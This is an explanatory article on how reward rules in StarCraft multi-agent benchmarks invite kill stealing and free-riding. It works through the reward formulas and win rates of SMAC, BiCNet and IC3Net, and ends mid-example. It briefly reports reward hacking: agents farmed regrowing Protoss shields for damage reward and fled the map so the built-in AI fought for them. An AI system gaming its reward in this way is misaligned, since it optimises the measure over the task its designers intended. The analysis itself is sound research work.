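# Kill stealing and free-riding when StarCraft agents are rewarded individually

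## StarCraft battles, team rewards and individual rewards

Kill stealing and free-riding are two ways a learning agent can collect reward for its teammates' work. Both are possible in the small StarCraft II battles that researchers use to test teams of learning agents, because a separate agent controls each soldier and the researchers have to choose how to reward it. Suppose an allied marine, the game's basic infantry unit, fires seven shots at an enemy marine and cuts it from 45 hit points to 3. A second allied marine then walks into range and kills the enemy with one shot.

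If one marine takes 42 hit points off an enemy and a second takes the last 3, a reward based on damage credits them with 42 and 3 points respectively. If the reward goes to whoever fires the last shot, the second marine gets all of it. These experiments usually give every agent on the team the same reward, including one whose marine stood at the back of the map and never fired. Different rules for attributing reward can therefore favour quite different conduct in the same battle, and learning agents tend to drift towards whatever earns more reward.

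### One agent for each unit

StarCraft players distinguish macromanagement, which covers the economy and the overall plan, from micromanagement, which is controlling where each unit stands in a fight, what it shoots at and when it retreats. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 battles that involve only micromanagement. The armies are equal in some battles, while in others the enemy has extra units, as when five marines face six. A few battles require a particular trick, such as holding a narrow passage with 6 units against 24. The learning side wins by killing every enemy before time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat.

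An agent in SMAC sees a circle of radius nine around its unit. It receives the position, health, shield and type of each living unit inside the circle, and the last actions of the teammates it can see. It can't distinguish a teammate outside the circle from a dead one. The agent then moves in one of four directions, attacks a particular enemy, or stops. Medivacs, which are flying healers, heal teammates instead of attacking. An agent can attack only enemies within a radius of six, so it often has to move closer first.

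In ordinary StarCraft II, an idle unit that comes under fire shoots back without waiting for an order. Samvelyan and colleagues switched off this automatic response for allied units but left it on for the enemy. This bears directly on free-riding, because an agent that has not learned to fight contributes nothing.

*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) rebuilds the SMAC benchmark in Python so that it runs without StarCraft II, in about 100 megabytes of memory instead of 600. As in SMAC, each decision covers eight game steps of a sixteenth of a second. But attacks in SMAClite land instantly, with no projectiles or animations, and units act in a random order within each game step. If two marines are both ready to fire at an enemy with 3 hit points left, that order determines which of them gets the kill, so a reward for the last shot would depend partly on chance. Agents trained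 in SMAClite and moved to SMAC without further training did better than barely trained agents in all six battles tested, but in five of the six they scored well below their SMAClite scores.

Samvelyan and colleagues describe the enemy army as controlled by the game's built-in AI on the "very difficult" setting. Michalski and colleagues changed the difficulty level in three battles while holding the random seed fixed, and then removed the AI player altogether. The enemy units did exactly the same thing every time. Apparently they follow a single order, written into the map file, to march towards a point and attack whatever they meet. This is convenient for studying reward rules, because a difference in behaviour between agents trained under two rules cannot come from the enemy learning to play differently.

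By 2023 the best algorithms won nearly all of SMAC's battles, but Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *SMACv2*, showed that many of those battles were less demanding than people had assumed. They trained agents that could see only the clock and their own identity number. In all but four SMAC battles, these agents could learn a reasonable policy, essentially by memorising a sequence of moves. The successor benchmark, SMACv2, draws unit types and starting positions at random for each battle and replaces SMAC's uniform ranges with each unit type's own sight and attack range, subject to a minimum attack range of 2. Agents limited to the clock and their identity number learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map.

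A SMAC unit that arrives just in time for the last shot may look as if it is stealing a kill when it is only replaying a memorised script, whereas in SMACv2 it would have to respond to what it sees. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict trained agents' estimates of future reward with parts of the input hidden, and in SMACv2 enemy health was the most important single feature. An agent needs that information to co-operate in killing an enemy, and would also need it to wait for a weakened one.

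### Focus fire and overkill

In focus fire, several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then turn to the next. This works because a wounded unit shoots as hard as a healthy one, so wounding an enemy doesn't reduce the damage the team takes until that enemy dies.

Michalski and colleagues modelled an example unit on the StarCraft II marine. Like the marine, it has 45 hit points, deals 6 damage per shot and has no armour. One such unit therefore needs eight shots to kill another. The first seven remove 42 hit points, and the eighth removes only the last 3.

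Suppose four marines fight four others, all firing at the same pace. If the marines on each side all pick different targets, all eight die on the eighth volley. If one side concentrates its fire while the other still spreads its shots evenly, the focused side kills one enemy every two volleys. Over eight volleys, the enemy then fires 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 20 shots instead of 32. Each marine on the focused side takes five hits, or 30 damage, and all four survive with 15 hit points.

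Concentrating fire can lead to overkill, however, which is damage beyond what was needed to kill the target. Five marines that fire together at one enemy marine deal 30 damage with the first volley and leave it with 15 hit points. Three more shots would kill it. If all five fire again, two shots achieve nothing and half of a third is wasted, so the team has used 60 points of damage on a 45-point target and none on the next enemy. To play well, some units need to switch targets early, and often that isn't enough. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a simple script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until it dies, and it did rather poorly across the benchmark.

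Any attribution rule will have difficulty crediting the eighth shot. It does half as much damage as each of the others, but without it the enemy keeps shooting. A marine that steps in to fire it may be doing exactly what the team needs.

### Policies, returns and the two objectives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more in later attempts. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent has seen and done so far. The return is the total reward over a battle, usually with later rewards discounted. The SMAC experiments use a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 90% of its value.

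An agent trained this way has no information about what its designers intended. SMAC's default reward scheme rewards the team for damage, including damage to shields, and for kills and victory. The Protoss, one of the game's three factions, have shields that grow back when they aren't being attacked. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let their shields recover and then shot the shields down again for more reward.

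Under a shared reward, all agents receive the same reward at each time step, based on what the team achieved. Under an individual reward, each agent receives its own amount, meant to reflect what that agent did. In a SMACv2 experiment, *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) sets each agent's individual reward as a share of the team's reward proportional to the damage that agent contributed, and compares this with giving every agent the team average.

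Individual rewards do not by themselves make agents selfish. That depends on what the training maximises, and Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, separate two possibilities:

| Each agent maximises its own return | All agents maximise the sum of returns |
|---|---|
| $J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t^{(i)}\right]$ | $J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \gamma^t r_t^{(j)}\right]$ |

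Here $r_t^{(i)}$ is the reward of agent $i$ at time $t$, $M$ is the number of agents, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many battles. Kapoor and colleagues call the left-hand objective "greedy". Under the right-hand objective, an agent should sometimes give up some of its own reward so that the group earns more.

When agents share a reward, the two objectives are equivalent, because the sum is $M$ times what any one agent receives. They differ when rewards are individual. In the example of the two marines, if only the unit that fires the last shot is rewarded for a kill, the second marine gains under the greedy objective by taking that shot from the first. When the agents maximize the sum instead, the kill is worth the same whoever fires the last shot, and all that matters is how soon the enemy dies and how few shots the team wastes on it.

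Maximising the sum of the agents' rewards brings back the problem of credit assignment, working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's result, which greedy agents mostly avoid. In the methods that Kapoor and colleagues analyse, an agent's update depends on a sum of estimates, one for the effect of its action on each agent's future reward. Many of these terms are pure noise because the action did not affect that teammate. If each of the $M$ estimates has variance $v$, the sum has variance $Mv$ when the errors are independent and $M^2v$ when they are perfectly correlated. For five marines, the sum has between 5 and 25 times the variance of a single estimate, so an agent needs more battles to learn which of its actions helped.

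How much this hurts in StarCraft is less clear than the algebra suggests. *Avalon-M1* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, notes that agents that share one set of network weights and learn independently from the team reward alone have matched methods with elaborate credit assignment on the same StarCraft benchmarks. But those results measure how well the team does, and a team can win even when one of its agents is free-riding.

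Rewarding each agent for its own results gives a cleaner signal but carries a different risk. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022) notes that local rewards speed up learning but can cause selfish behaviour that lowers the team's final performance.

### Kill stealing and free-riding

The term "kill stealing" comes from online multiplayer games. Many of them give all the credit for a kill, including the loot or experience points, to the player who lands the last hit. One player can wear a monster down for a minute and another can take the whole reward with a single blow. Players consider this bad manners, although they disagree about cases where the late arrival stopped an enemy from escaping. Some newer games remove most of the motive by splitting the reward in proportion to the damage each player dealt.

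A learning agent steals a kill when it collects the credit for a kill after its teammates did most of the damage, whether or not it intended to. This can't happen under a fully shared reward, because no agent has individual credit for another to take. No published study appears to have counted stolen kills in SMAC, SMACv2 or SMAClite. A reward formula can show that stealing would increase an agent's reward, but showing that trained agents do it requires a record of which agent damaged which unit, and when.

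Free-riding is the broader idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry *The Free Rider Problem*, describes a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give a version for learning agents. Each agent receives the shared reward minus a private cost for its own effort:

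$$u_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i)$$

For a two-agent game with symmetric rewards and costs, Qu and colleagues measure free-riding by the difference between the two agents' average costs. In one of their examples, the team earns 1 point if at least one agent works. Suppose work costs 0.2 and only one agent works. The idle agent gets 1 and would get 0.8 if it joined in, while the working agent gets 0.8 and would get nothing if it stopped, so neither has a reason to change. In their experiments on collaborative tasks, a standard algorithm, independent proximal policy optimisation, consistently settled into arrangements of this kind.

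SMAC does not quite fit the formula, since its default reward does not penalize a unit for firing or even for dying. An idle marine therefore gains nothing by holding back, and it would get more reward if it helped, because the whole team would. But the marine has no clear signal of this, because the score rises when its teammates fight well, whatever the marine itself is doing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces the "lazy agent" problem to this inability of agents to tell what they themselves contributed. Free-riding under a shared reward in SMAC is thus mostly a failure of learning.

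Individual rewards can encourage free-riding. A rule that rewards an agent only for its own damage gives an idle unit nothing, but many rules are looser. Units that do little still receive some reward if every agent gets a bonus for victory, or if a unit earns a share of the damage that others deal to an enemy it has merely touched. A reward for staying alive gives each agent a reason to avoid fighting, much like the private cost in Qu and colleagues' formula, so a marine can do well by keeping out of range while the others win.

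## The standard benchmark reward, paid equally to every unit

SMAC's default reward gives a team one point for every point of health or shield that the enemies lose, 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 points for winning, but nothing for staying alive. Samvelyan and colleagues scale these points so that a team can earn about 20 in any battle, and every agent receives the same reward at every time step. They encourage researchers to keep this default so that comparisons between algorithms are fair.

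### Five marines against six

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the three payments as a single sum. With the scaling included, the reward at time step $t$ is

$$r_t = \frac{20}{R_{\max}}\left(\sum_{e} d_{e,t} + 10\,k_t + 200\,w_t\right), \qquad R_{\max} = \sum_{e} H_e + 10N + 200$$

Here $d_{e,t}$ is the health and shield that enemy $e$ lost during the step, $k_t$ is the number of enemies that died, and $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and 0 otherwise. $H_e$ is enemy $e$'s starting health and shield, and $N$ is the number of enemies. $R_{\max}$ is therefore the reward a team collects by killing every enemy.

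In the battle of five marines against six, each enemy marine has 45 hit points and no shield:

| | Raw points | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Damage (6 × 45) | 270 | 10.2 |
| Kills (6 × 10) | 60 | 2.3 |
| Victory | 200 | 7.5 |
| Total | 530 | 20 |

One raw point is worth 20/530, or about 0.038. An ordinary shot of 6 damage earns 0.23. The eighth shot at a marine removes only its last 3 hit points but also earns the kill bonus, so it is worth 13 raw points, or 0.49. If that marine is the last enemy, the same shot earns 213 raw points, or about 8. A team that kills five marines and leaves the sixth with 3 hit points loses the battle but still earns 317 raw points, or about 12 of the possible 20.

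The kill bonus encourages focus fire, which the team needs. If only damage were rewarded, a marine would get more immediate reward from shooting a fresh enemy (6 points) than from finishing a wounded one (3 points). With the bonus, finishing the wounded enemy earns 13 points.

### Why no agent can steal a kill

No term in the formula refers to an allied agent. Suppose one marine has reduced an enemy to 3 hit points and a second marine is also in range. Whichever marine fires the last shot, the enemy loses 3 hit points and dies, the team earns 13 raw points, and all five agents receive 0.49. The second marine therefore gains nothing by taking the kill from the first.

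How the kill happens still matters to the team. If both marines fire, the team earns the same 13 points but wastes a shot that could have taken 6 hit points off another enemy. If both wait, the enemy keeps shooting. These outcomes affect the whole team, so they change every agent's reward equally.

### Why an agent can do nothing

The same missing term allows free-riding. A marine that stands at the back throughout a victory receives the same return of 20 as the marine that did most of the damage.

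If all five marines have an enemy with plenty of health in range at one decision, each marine that fires adds 6 raw points to the team's reward. If each of a marine's four teammates fires half the time, as might happen early in training, together they add 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6, which is as large as the effect of the marine's own shot. The marine can therefore receive 24 points for standing still while all its teammates fire, and 6 points for firing alone.

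The comparison is much harder over a whole battle. If the team wins half its battles, the victory bonus alone gives the total a standard deviation of 100 raw points. A naive comparison between battles with and without one particular shot would need about 4,400 battles for a difference of 6 points to reach two standard errors. Real algorithms need far fewer because they pool many similar decisions and subtract a prediction of the reward, but they still have to detect the same small effect in a large total.

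Teammates' random exploration adds to the noise. The Q-learning agents that Samvelyan and colleagues trained began by acting entirely at random, and after 50,000 time steps each still chose a random action 5% of the time. With four teammates, at least one therefore acted at random about 19% of the time. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, say this exploration makes an agent's learning signal very noisy under a shared reward, particularly in large teams.

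Since SMAC's default reward is never negative, a crude learning rule can reinforce idleness. The simplest policy-gradient method raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. If a marine stood still during a victory, the method makes it more likely to stand still again. Averaged over enough battles, firing should be reinforced more than idling, but a short run of lucky victories can push the policy toward idling.

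An idle agent also has only a weak incentive to join the fight when its teammates would win without it. Any victory over enemies that do not heal earns exactly $R_{\max}$, whether four or five marines fought and however many survived. If four marines would win anyway, a fifth can raise the team's return only by making the victory come sooner. With discounting, winning ten steps earlier makes the victory bonus worth about 10% more. In a battle as difficult as five against six, the fifth marine matters much more, because the team is likely to lose without it.

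### COMA's reward and the argument about sacrifice

An earlier version of the reward did account for the damage a team took while winning. Foerster and colleagues used it when they introduced COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method that estimates how much each agent's action changed the team's expected return. They tested COMA in the original StarCraft, in battles such as five marines against five. All agents received a reward equal to the damage dealt to the enemy minus half the damage the team took, plus 10 points per kill. A victory added 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

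Under that rule, each hit point a team loses in a battle it wins lowers its reward by 1.5 points, half a point for the damage taken and one point for the reduced remaining health. An idle marine that leaves its teammates to absorb 60 more damage therefore lowers everyone's reward by 90 points, even if they win. Because the reward is shared, the agent may not discover that its own idleness was responsible, but the total does include the reduction.

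Penalizing damage taken may teach agents to avoid the enemy early in training, because a team that fights badly can score below the zero it would get by staying out of range. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) rewarded damage dealt, with 10 points per kill and 200 for victory, and deducted nothing for damage taken. SMAC kept that formula. Its code still has a term for damage to allied units, with an adjustable weight, but by default it counts only the positive rewards (*UneVEn*, 2020).

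Foerster and colleagues also write that they did not reward agents individually because such rewards are not generally available in cooperative tasks and "often fail to encourage individual agents to sacrifice for the greater good". Failing to encourage sacrifice is milder than discouraging it, but individual rewards can discourage it too if they include a penalty for damage taken. Suppose the reward is damage dealt minus half of damage taken, and a marine walks forward to draw fire, takes 40 damage, and so allows its teammates to deal 60 more than they otherwise would. The team gains 60 − 20 = 40 points. If each marine were instead rewarded only for its own damage dealt and taken, the one in front would lose 20 points while its teammates gained 60.

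The argument depends on what the agents maximise. In this example, a marine that maximises its own return will learn to stay back. If all the marines maximise the sum of their individual returns, the sacrifice is worth 40 points to each of them, just as it is under a shared reward. Without the penalty for damage taken, the marine in front loses only the reward for damage it might have dealt had it lived. Foerster and colleagues did not test the claim, because every method in their experiments, including those with independent learners, used the shared reward. Their objection to individual rewards also does not cover kill stealing.

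### The win rates of 2019

When Samvelyan and colleagues released SMAC, they compared several algorithms trained on the shared reward. In independent Q-learning, each agent estimates how much team reward will follow from each of its actions, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. QMIX also gives each agent its own estimates, but during training a second network combines them into one estimate for the whole team. That network can use information about the entire battlefield, and the team's estimate never falls when an agent's estimate rises.

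The table gives the median percentage of test battles won at the end of training:

| Battle | Allied units | Independent Q-learning | COMA | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z: 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 8 | 10 | 1 | 97 |
| 5m_vs_6m: 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 49 | 1 | 70 |
| 2c_vs_64zg: 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 2 | 7 | 0 | 58 |
| bane_vs_bane: 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side | 24 | 99 | 64 | 85 |

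Lazy agents may explain part of the gap between independent Q-learning and QMIX, but that explanation fits the rest of the table poorly. COMA was designed to separate an agent's contribution from its teammates', yet it won 1% of the battles on each of 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute its weak results to inefficient use of data, because unlike the Q-learning methods it doesn't reuse old battles.

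Team size doesn't explain the results well either. On bane_vs_bane, each agent has 23 teammates and should have the most trouble identifying its own contribution, yet independent Q-learning beat QMIX. On 2c_vs_64zg, each agent has only one teammate, yet independent Q-learning won 7% of its battles, compared with 58% for QMIX. With 64 possible targets, that battle is difficult for reasons that have little to do with sharing credit.

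Rashid and colleagues had seen independent Q-learning fail in similar battles a year earlier, and they attributed the failure to agents learning at the same time. While one agent learns how to respond to its teammates, the teammates change too, so its estimates keep going out of date. Their account of the training runs supports this. The independent learners soon found a simple and fairly successful strategy, attacking the first enemy they saw. They then began moving around as they explored, and their win rate dropped sharply and never recovered. Since they had learned to fight before losing the skill, their failure did not come from never having had a reason to fight.

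In the 2019 experiments all agents also shared one network, so what it learned from one marine's shots was available to the others. This makes a permanently idle marine less likely. It is still possible, because the network also received each agent's identity number and could treat the agents differently, and we can't tell from win rates whether it happened.

The figures are also old: Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Bridge*, describe SMAC as close to saturation.

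### Shields that grow back

Sharing the reward prevents agents from competing for credit, but it does not make damage a good measure of progress. For example, in *AI Finds A Way*, Mikayel Samvelyan, the first author of the SMAC paper, describes agents that let Protoss shields recover in order to shoot them down again.

A Zealot, the basic Protoss infantry unit, has 100 hit points and a 50-point shield. When it dies, the team gets the 10-point kill bonus and can earn nothing more from it. Each time its shield refills, the team can earn another 50 points by depleting it again, and can still kill the Zealot afterwards. The reward is scaled as if each point of health and shield were removed only once, so a team that repeatedly depletes shields can earn more than the nominal maximum of 20.

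The cycle increases the team's reward because the rule adds points for what enemies lose but subtracts none for what they regain. If the rule subtracted a point for every shield point regrown, shooting down a shield, letting it recover and shooting it down again would give the team the same 50 points as shooting it down once.

Shields recharge only after ten seconds out of combat, according to *JaxMARL* (2023), which includes SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC's battles. Waiting that long takes about 20 SMAC decisions, which reduces the discounted value of every later reward by about 18%. SMAX's designers considered shields unlikely to recharge within a battle, so they removed them and gave Protoss units extra health. Samvelyan's account shows that agents did wait long enough for shields to recharge, but it is an anecdote without figures, so we can't tell from it how common the behaviour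 was or how much reward it brought.

These agents cooperated, in a sense, on the wrong task. They were not stealing from one another, and none of them needed to be idle while others worked. Rewarding each agent for its own damage would leave this incentive in place and could also make the agents compete to shoot the shield.

Rewarding only the result removes the incentive to farm damage. SMAC has an option that gives +1 for a victory and −1 for a defeat, but this signal arrives only at the end, and agents can still exploit it. Jakob Foerster recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that in early experiments without rewards for damage or kills, the agents' reward rose as hoped. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units running out of the area where the agents controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which was never meant to take part, then took over and fought for them. The whole team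 was free-riding on it, and the researchers had to change the environment's boundaries to stop this.

### Shared rewards in 2026

Researchers usually reward the whole team, even when they study credit assignment. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the default rewards for damage, kills and victory in both SMAC and SMACv2. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) also trains on a shared team reward in SMAC and calls this standard protocol. Such methods divide credit inside the learning algorithm and leave the benchmark's reward unchanged, which keeps their win rates comparable with earlier ones.

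New benchmarks have followed the same practice. In Two-Bridge, five marines start on a map that a cliff divides in two, with two bridges across it. They can win either by killing all the enemies or by bringing a marine to a beacon. Panda and colleagues trained teams with QMIX and with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a standard algorithm for training teams of agents. In both cases every marine received the same reward:

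$$r_t = b_t + c_t + 0.05\,(D_t - L_t) + k_t + z_t$$

Here $b_t$ and $c_t$ are the average distances by which the living marines moved closer to the beacon and to the centre of the enemy group. $D_t$ is the health the enemies lost, $L_t$ is the health the marines lost, and $k_t$ is again the number of enemies that died. The last term, $z_t$, is 25 for reaching the beacon, 10 for killing all the enemies, −10 for losing all the marines and −15 for running out of time.

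Under this reward, a unit can stay idle and still benefit from the others' movement. Suppose four marines each move 2 units closer to the beacon while the fifth stands still. The average is 1.6, and all five receive it. If the fifth had also moved 2 units closer, they would each have received 2. The final bonus depends even less on what each marine does, because a single marine near the beacon earns all five agents the 25 points.

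Panda and colleagues saw idle marines in their first pilot runs, but a single controller commanded all five units, so the marines were not free-riding on one another. The controller mostly moved one marine at a time, turning to another only when the first had died, and in some runs the remaining marines then stood idle until time ran out. The pilot's reward probably contributed, since it measured progress towards the beacon by the position of one designated marine, and moving the others there earned nothing. The later version averages over all living marines. Idle units are therefore not enough to diagnose free-riding, even when the reward is shared.

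In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) used SMAX, where by default half the return comes from damage and half from winning. They compared three team rewards in a SMACv2 battle with ten allied units. All three rewarded the final result. One added a reward for damage at each step, another added a bonus for each kill, and the third added nothing.

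The kill-only version shows the effect of sharing the reward. With ten enemies, each kill earns a tenth of the victory bonus, and damaging an enemy earns nothing until it dies. If only the unit that fired the last shot received the reward for a kill, agents would have a very strong incentive to steal kills. Giving the reward to the whole team removes that incentive, but the agents that fired the earlier shots have to learn from a reward that arrives late and is the same for a marine that never fired.

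Osman and colleagues found that the choice of reward greatly affected how often the agents won. They warn that a detailed team reward must still solve the credit assignment problem implicitly, and that small errors in it can produce degenerate cooperation.

The shared reward persists partly for comparability and partly because of the software. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that SMAC does not support agent-specific rewards, whereas researchers can modify SMAClite to extract them. The paper also notes that when agents are rewarded individually, the large reward for a kill can encourage them to steal kills from one another.

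## Two early per-unit rewards that also credit teammates' damage

Before SMAC made a shared reward the standard, at least two research groups gave each unit in the original StarCraft its own reward. Neither group gave a bonus to the unit that fired the killing shot, so their agents had little reason to steal kills. But each unit also received credit for damage its teammates dealt, which can reward free-riding.

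### BiCNet's local reward

Peng, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets for Learning to Play StarCraft Combat Games*, introduced BiCNet, a network in which agents pass information to one another before they act. They started from a global reward, the same for every agent:

$$r = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{enemies } j} \Delta R_j \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{allies } i} \Delta R_i$$

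Here $\Delta R$ is the health a unit lost since the previous time step, $M$ is the number of enemies, and $N$ is the number of allies. The reward is positive when the average enemy loses more health than the average ally. It has no separate term for kills or victory.

Peng and colleagues then replaced this with a local reward, for two reasons. Teamwork in a battle usually has a local structure that a team-wide average ignores, and in practice each agent tends to have its own objective. Neither reason has to do with idle units. With slightly simplified notation, the reward of agent $i$ is

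$$r_i = \frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{j \in E_i} \Delta R_j \;-\; \frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{i' \in U_i} \Delta R_{i'}$$

$E_i$ is the list of the $K$ enemies with which agent $i$ is currently interacting, $U_i$ is the corresponding list of $K$ allied units, and $|E_i|$ and $|U_i|$ are their lengths. The definition does not specify what counts as interacting, but distance is the most likely criterion, since the network also groups agents by location.

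In an example with $K = 2$, three marines fight side by side and have the same two enemies on their lists. The first enemy has 3 hit points left and the second is unhurt. In one time step, one marine kills the first enemy, another hits the second for 6 points, and the third marine does nothing. If no ally is hit, all three marines receive (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. Their rewards would be the same if the two that fired had swapped targets, so neither gains by taking the kill from the other.

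An idle marine can receive a larger reward than one that is fighting. Suppose a fourth marine is alone on the flank and hits one of the two enemies on its own list for 6. It receives 6/2 = 3, while the idle marine receives 4.5 for standing near two teammates who are firing. The idle marine would still do better by firing, because another 6 damage to the healthy enemy would raise the average by 3, and all three marines in the group would receive 7.5. An agent's shot therefore adds half its damage to the agent's own reward when $K = 2$, and a fifth when $K = 5$. A larger $K$ makes the reward more like the global one and an agent's own contribution harder to detect.

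Read literally, the second half of the formula does not reduce a marine's reward for its own injuries, because Peng and colleagues describe the lists as containing other agents. If an enemy hits the first marine for 6 in the same time step, that marine still receives 4.5, while the reward for each of its two neighbours drops to 4.5 − 6/2 = 1.5. The rule therefore does not directly penalise a unit for drawing fire, although Foerster and colleagues objected that individual rewards often fail to encourage sacrifice.

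### What the agents maximised

Peng and colleagues trained BiCNet's agents to maximise the sum of all the local rewards, so an agent gains nothing by taking reward from a teammate. The agents still have some incentive to free-ride by standing near a fight that is going well, because each hit point that an enemy loses adds $1/K$ to the reward of every agent with that enemy on its list. In the example, the three marines in the group receive 13.5 points between them. If another idle marine walks over from an empty part of the map and the same two enemies enter its list, it also receives 4.5 points, and the sum rises to 18 although the enemies lost no more health.

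The double counting also favours focus fire. With $K = 2$, a shot that deals 6 damage adds 3 to the sum if the target is on one agent's list and 12 if it is on four agents' lists.

### BiCNet's battles

Peng and colleagues report that BiCNet agents learned to focus fire even though their reward has no kill bonus to encourage it. In a battle of 15 marines against 16, the agents split into roughly three groups that concentrated on different enemies. Three to five marines usually shot at the same enemy, which limited overkill. Peng and colleagues credit this behaviour mainly to how the network groups nearby agents. Their evidence is screenshots of the battles, and they did not count wasted shots.

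The agents also learned to take turns drawing fire. Two Dragoons (walking artillery units) ran from an Ultralisk (a large melee beast) while a third attacked it. When the Ultralisk turned on the third, the other two came back. In a simpler battle, three marines fought one strengthened Zergling (a small melee creature). They learned this tactic only when the Zergling had more than 210 hit points and dealt 4 damage per hit.

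The table shows the percentage of 100 test games that each method won after 100,000 training steps. The first three methods are fixed rules, including StarCraft's own AI. The independent agents exchange no information. The fully connected network controls all the units together. GMEZO chooses the units' actions one after another, and CommNet gives each agent the average of its teammates' internal states.

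| Method | 20 marines v 30 Zerglings | 5 marines v 5 | 15 marines v 16 | 10 marines v 13 Zerglings | 15 Wraiths v 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in AI | 100 | 72 | 61 | 55 | 44 |
| Attack the weakest | 0 | 90 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Attack the closest | 87 | 70 | 67 | 41 | 30 |
| Independent agents | 94 | 31 | 59 | 52 | 31 |
| Fully connected | 0 | 8 | 44 | 43 | 46 |
| GMEZO | 88 | 91 | 63 | 57 | 42 |
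| CommNet | 100 | 95 | 68 | 44 | 47 |
| BiCNet | 100 | 92 | 71 | 64 | 53 |

BiCNet came first outright in three battles, though with 100 test games a lead of 71 to 68 could easily be chance. The rule of attacking the weakest enemy won 90% of games with five marines and none with fifteen. Overkill is a likely reason, since a volley from fifteen marines at 6 damage each totals 90, and a marine in the original StarCraft has only 40 hit points.

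These results do not show what the local reward contributed, because the comparison does not include BiCNet trained on the global reward. Peng and colleagues mention a strong correlation between the rewards they specified and the policies the agents learned, but leave it for later work. They did not look for free-riding, and win rates and screenshots would not reveal a marine that was rewarded for its neighbours' damage while contributing little itself.

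### IC3Net and the enemies an agent has attacked

In *Learning When to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018) trained each agent to maximise its own reward. Their network, IC3Net, lets an agent decide at every time step whether to share its internal state with its teammates. In the combat task, ten marines start in scattered positions and have 60 time steps to find and kill three Zealots.

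At each time step, a marine's reward reflects the change in its own health and the health lost by "each of the enemies it has attacked till now". Written as a formula, this is

$$r_{i,t} = (h_{i,t} - h_{i,t-1}) + \sum_{e \in A_{i,t}} (h_{e,t-1} - h_{e,t}) - 0.01\,q_{i,t}$$

where $h$ is a unit's health as a fraction of its maximum, $A_{i,t}$ is the set of enemies that agent $i$ has attacked so far, and $q_{i,t}$ is 1 when the agent is not involved in combat and 0 otherwise. An enemy never leaves the set once the agent has attacked it. A marine that hits an enemy once therefore receives credit for all the health that enemy loses afterwards, whoever fires the shots.

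Suppose two marines kill an enemy that has 45 hit points and needs eight shots. One marine fires once and the other fires the remaining seven. The payments depend on when the single shot comes:

| When the single shot comes | Marine that fires once | Marine that fires seven times |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45/45 = 1.00 | 39/45 = 0.87 |
| Last | 3/45 = 0.07 | 45/45 = 1.00 |

In the first case, the marine that dealt 13% of the damage receives more than the marine that dealt 87%. A marine that arrives for the last shot earns almost nothing, so the rule discourages kill stealing, but it rewards an early hit. A greedy marine would do well to shoot every enemy once at the start of the battle, spreading its fire instead of focusing it, and then stay out of danger.

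Summed over the whole team, however, the rewards for the enemy's health come to 1 if a single marine fires all eight shots, and to 192/45, or about 4.3, if eight marines fire one shot each in turn. Agents that maximised this sum would therefore have a reason to attack the same enemy together.

Singh and colleagues explain that the deduction of 0.01 is meant to stop agents from slacking while the team looks for the enemy. It does little to deter a marine from hiding after it shoots, because twenty time steps out of combat reduce its reward by 0.2, the same as losing a fifth of its health.

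### The rewards at the end of the battle

The terminal rewards are much larger. Singh and colleagues deduct three times the agent's own remaining health. If the team wins, the agent receives 5 points per enemy, 15 in this battle, plus three times its remaining health. If the team loses, they deduct three times the remaining health of all surviving enemies. The description is unclear about whether the deduction for the agent's own health also applies after a victory. If it does, it cancels the health bonus and every agent receives 15.

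In a hypothetical fight, two marines each hit all three Zealots at the start. One then hides and survives unhurt, while the other keeps fighting and dies. We ignore the small penalty for being out of combat, and assume that the deduction always applies and that dead units also receive terminal rewards.

- If the team wins, the marine that hid receives 3 + 15 = 18 and the marine that died receives 3 − 1 + 15 = 17.
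- If time runs out with two Zealots dead and the third at half health, both have earned 2.5 for damage and lose 1.5 for the surviving Zealot. The marine that hid also loses 3 for its own remaining health and ends with −2. The marine that died loses 1 for the health it lost in the fight and ends with 0.

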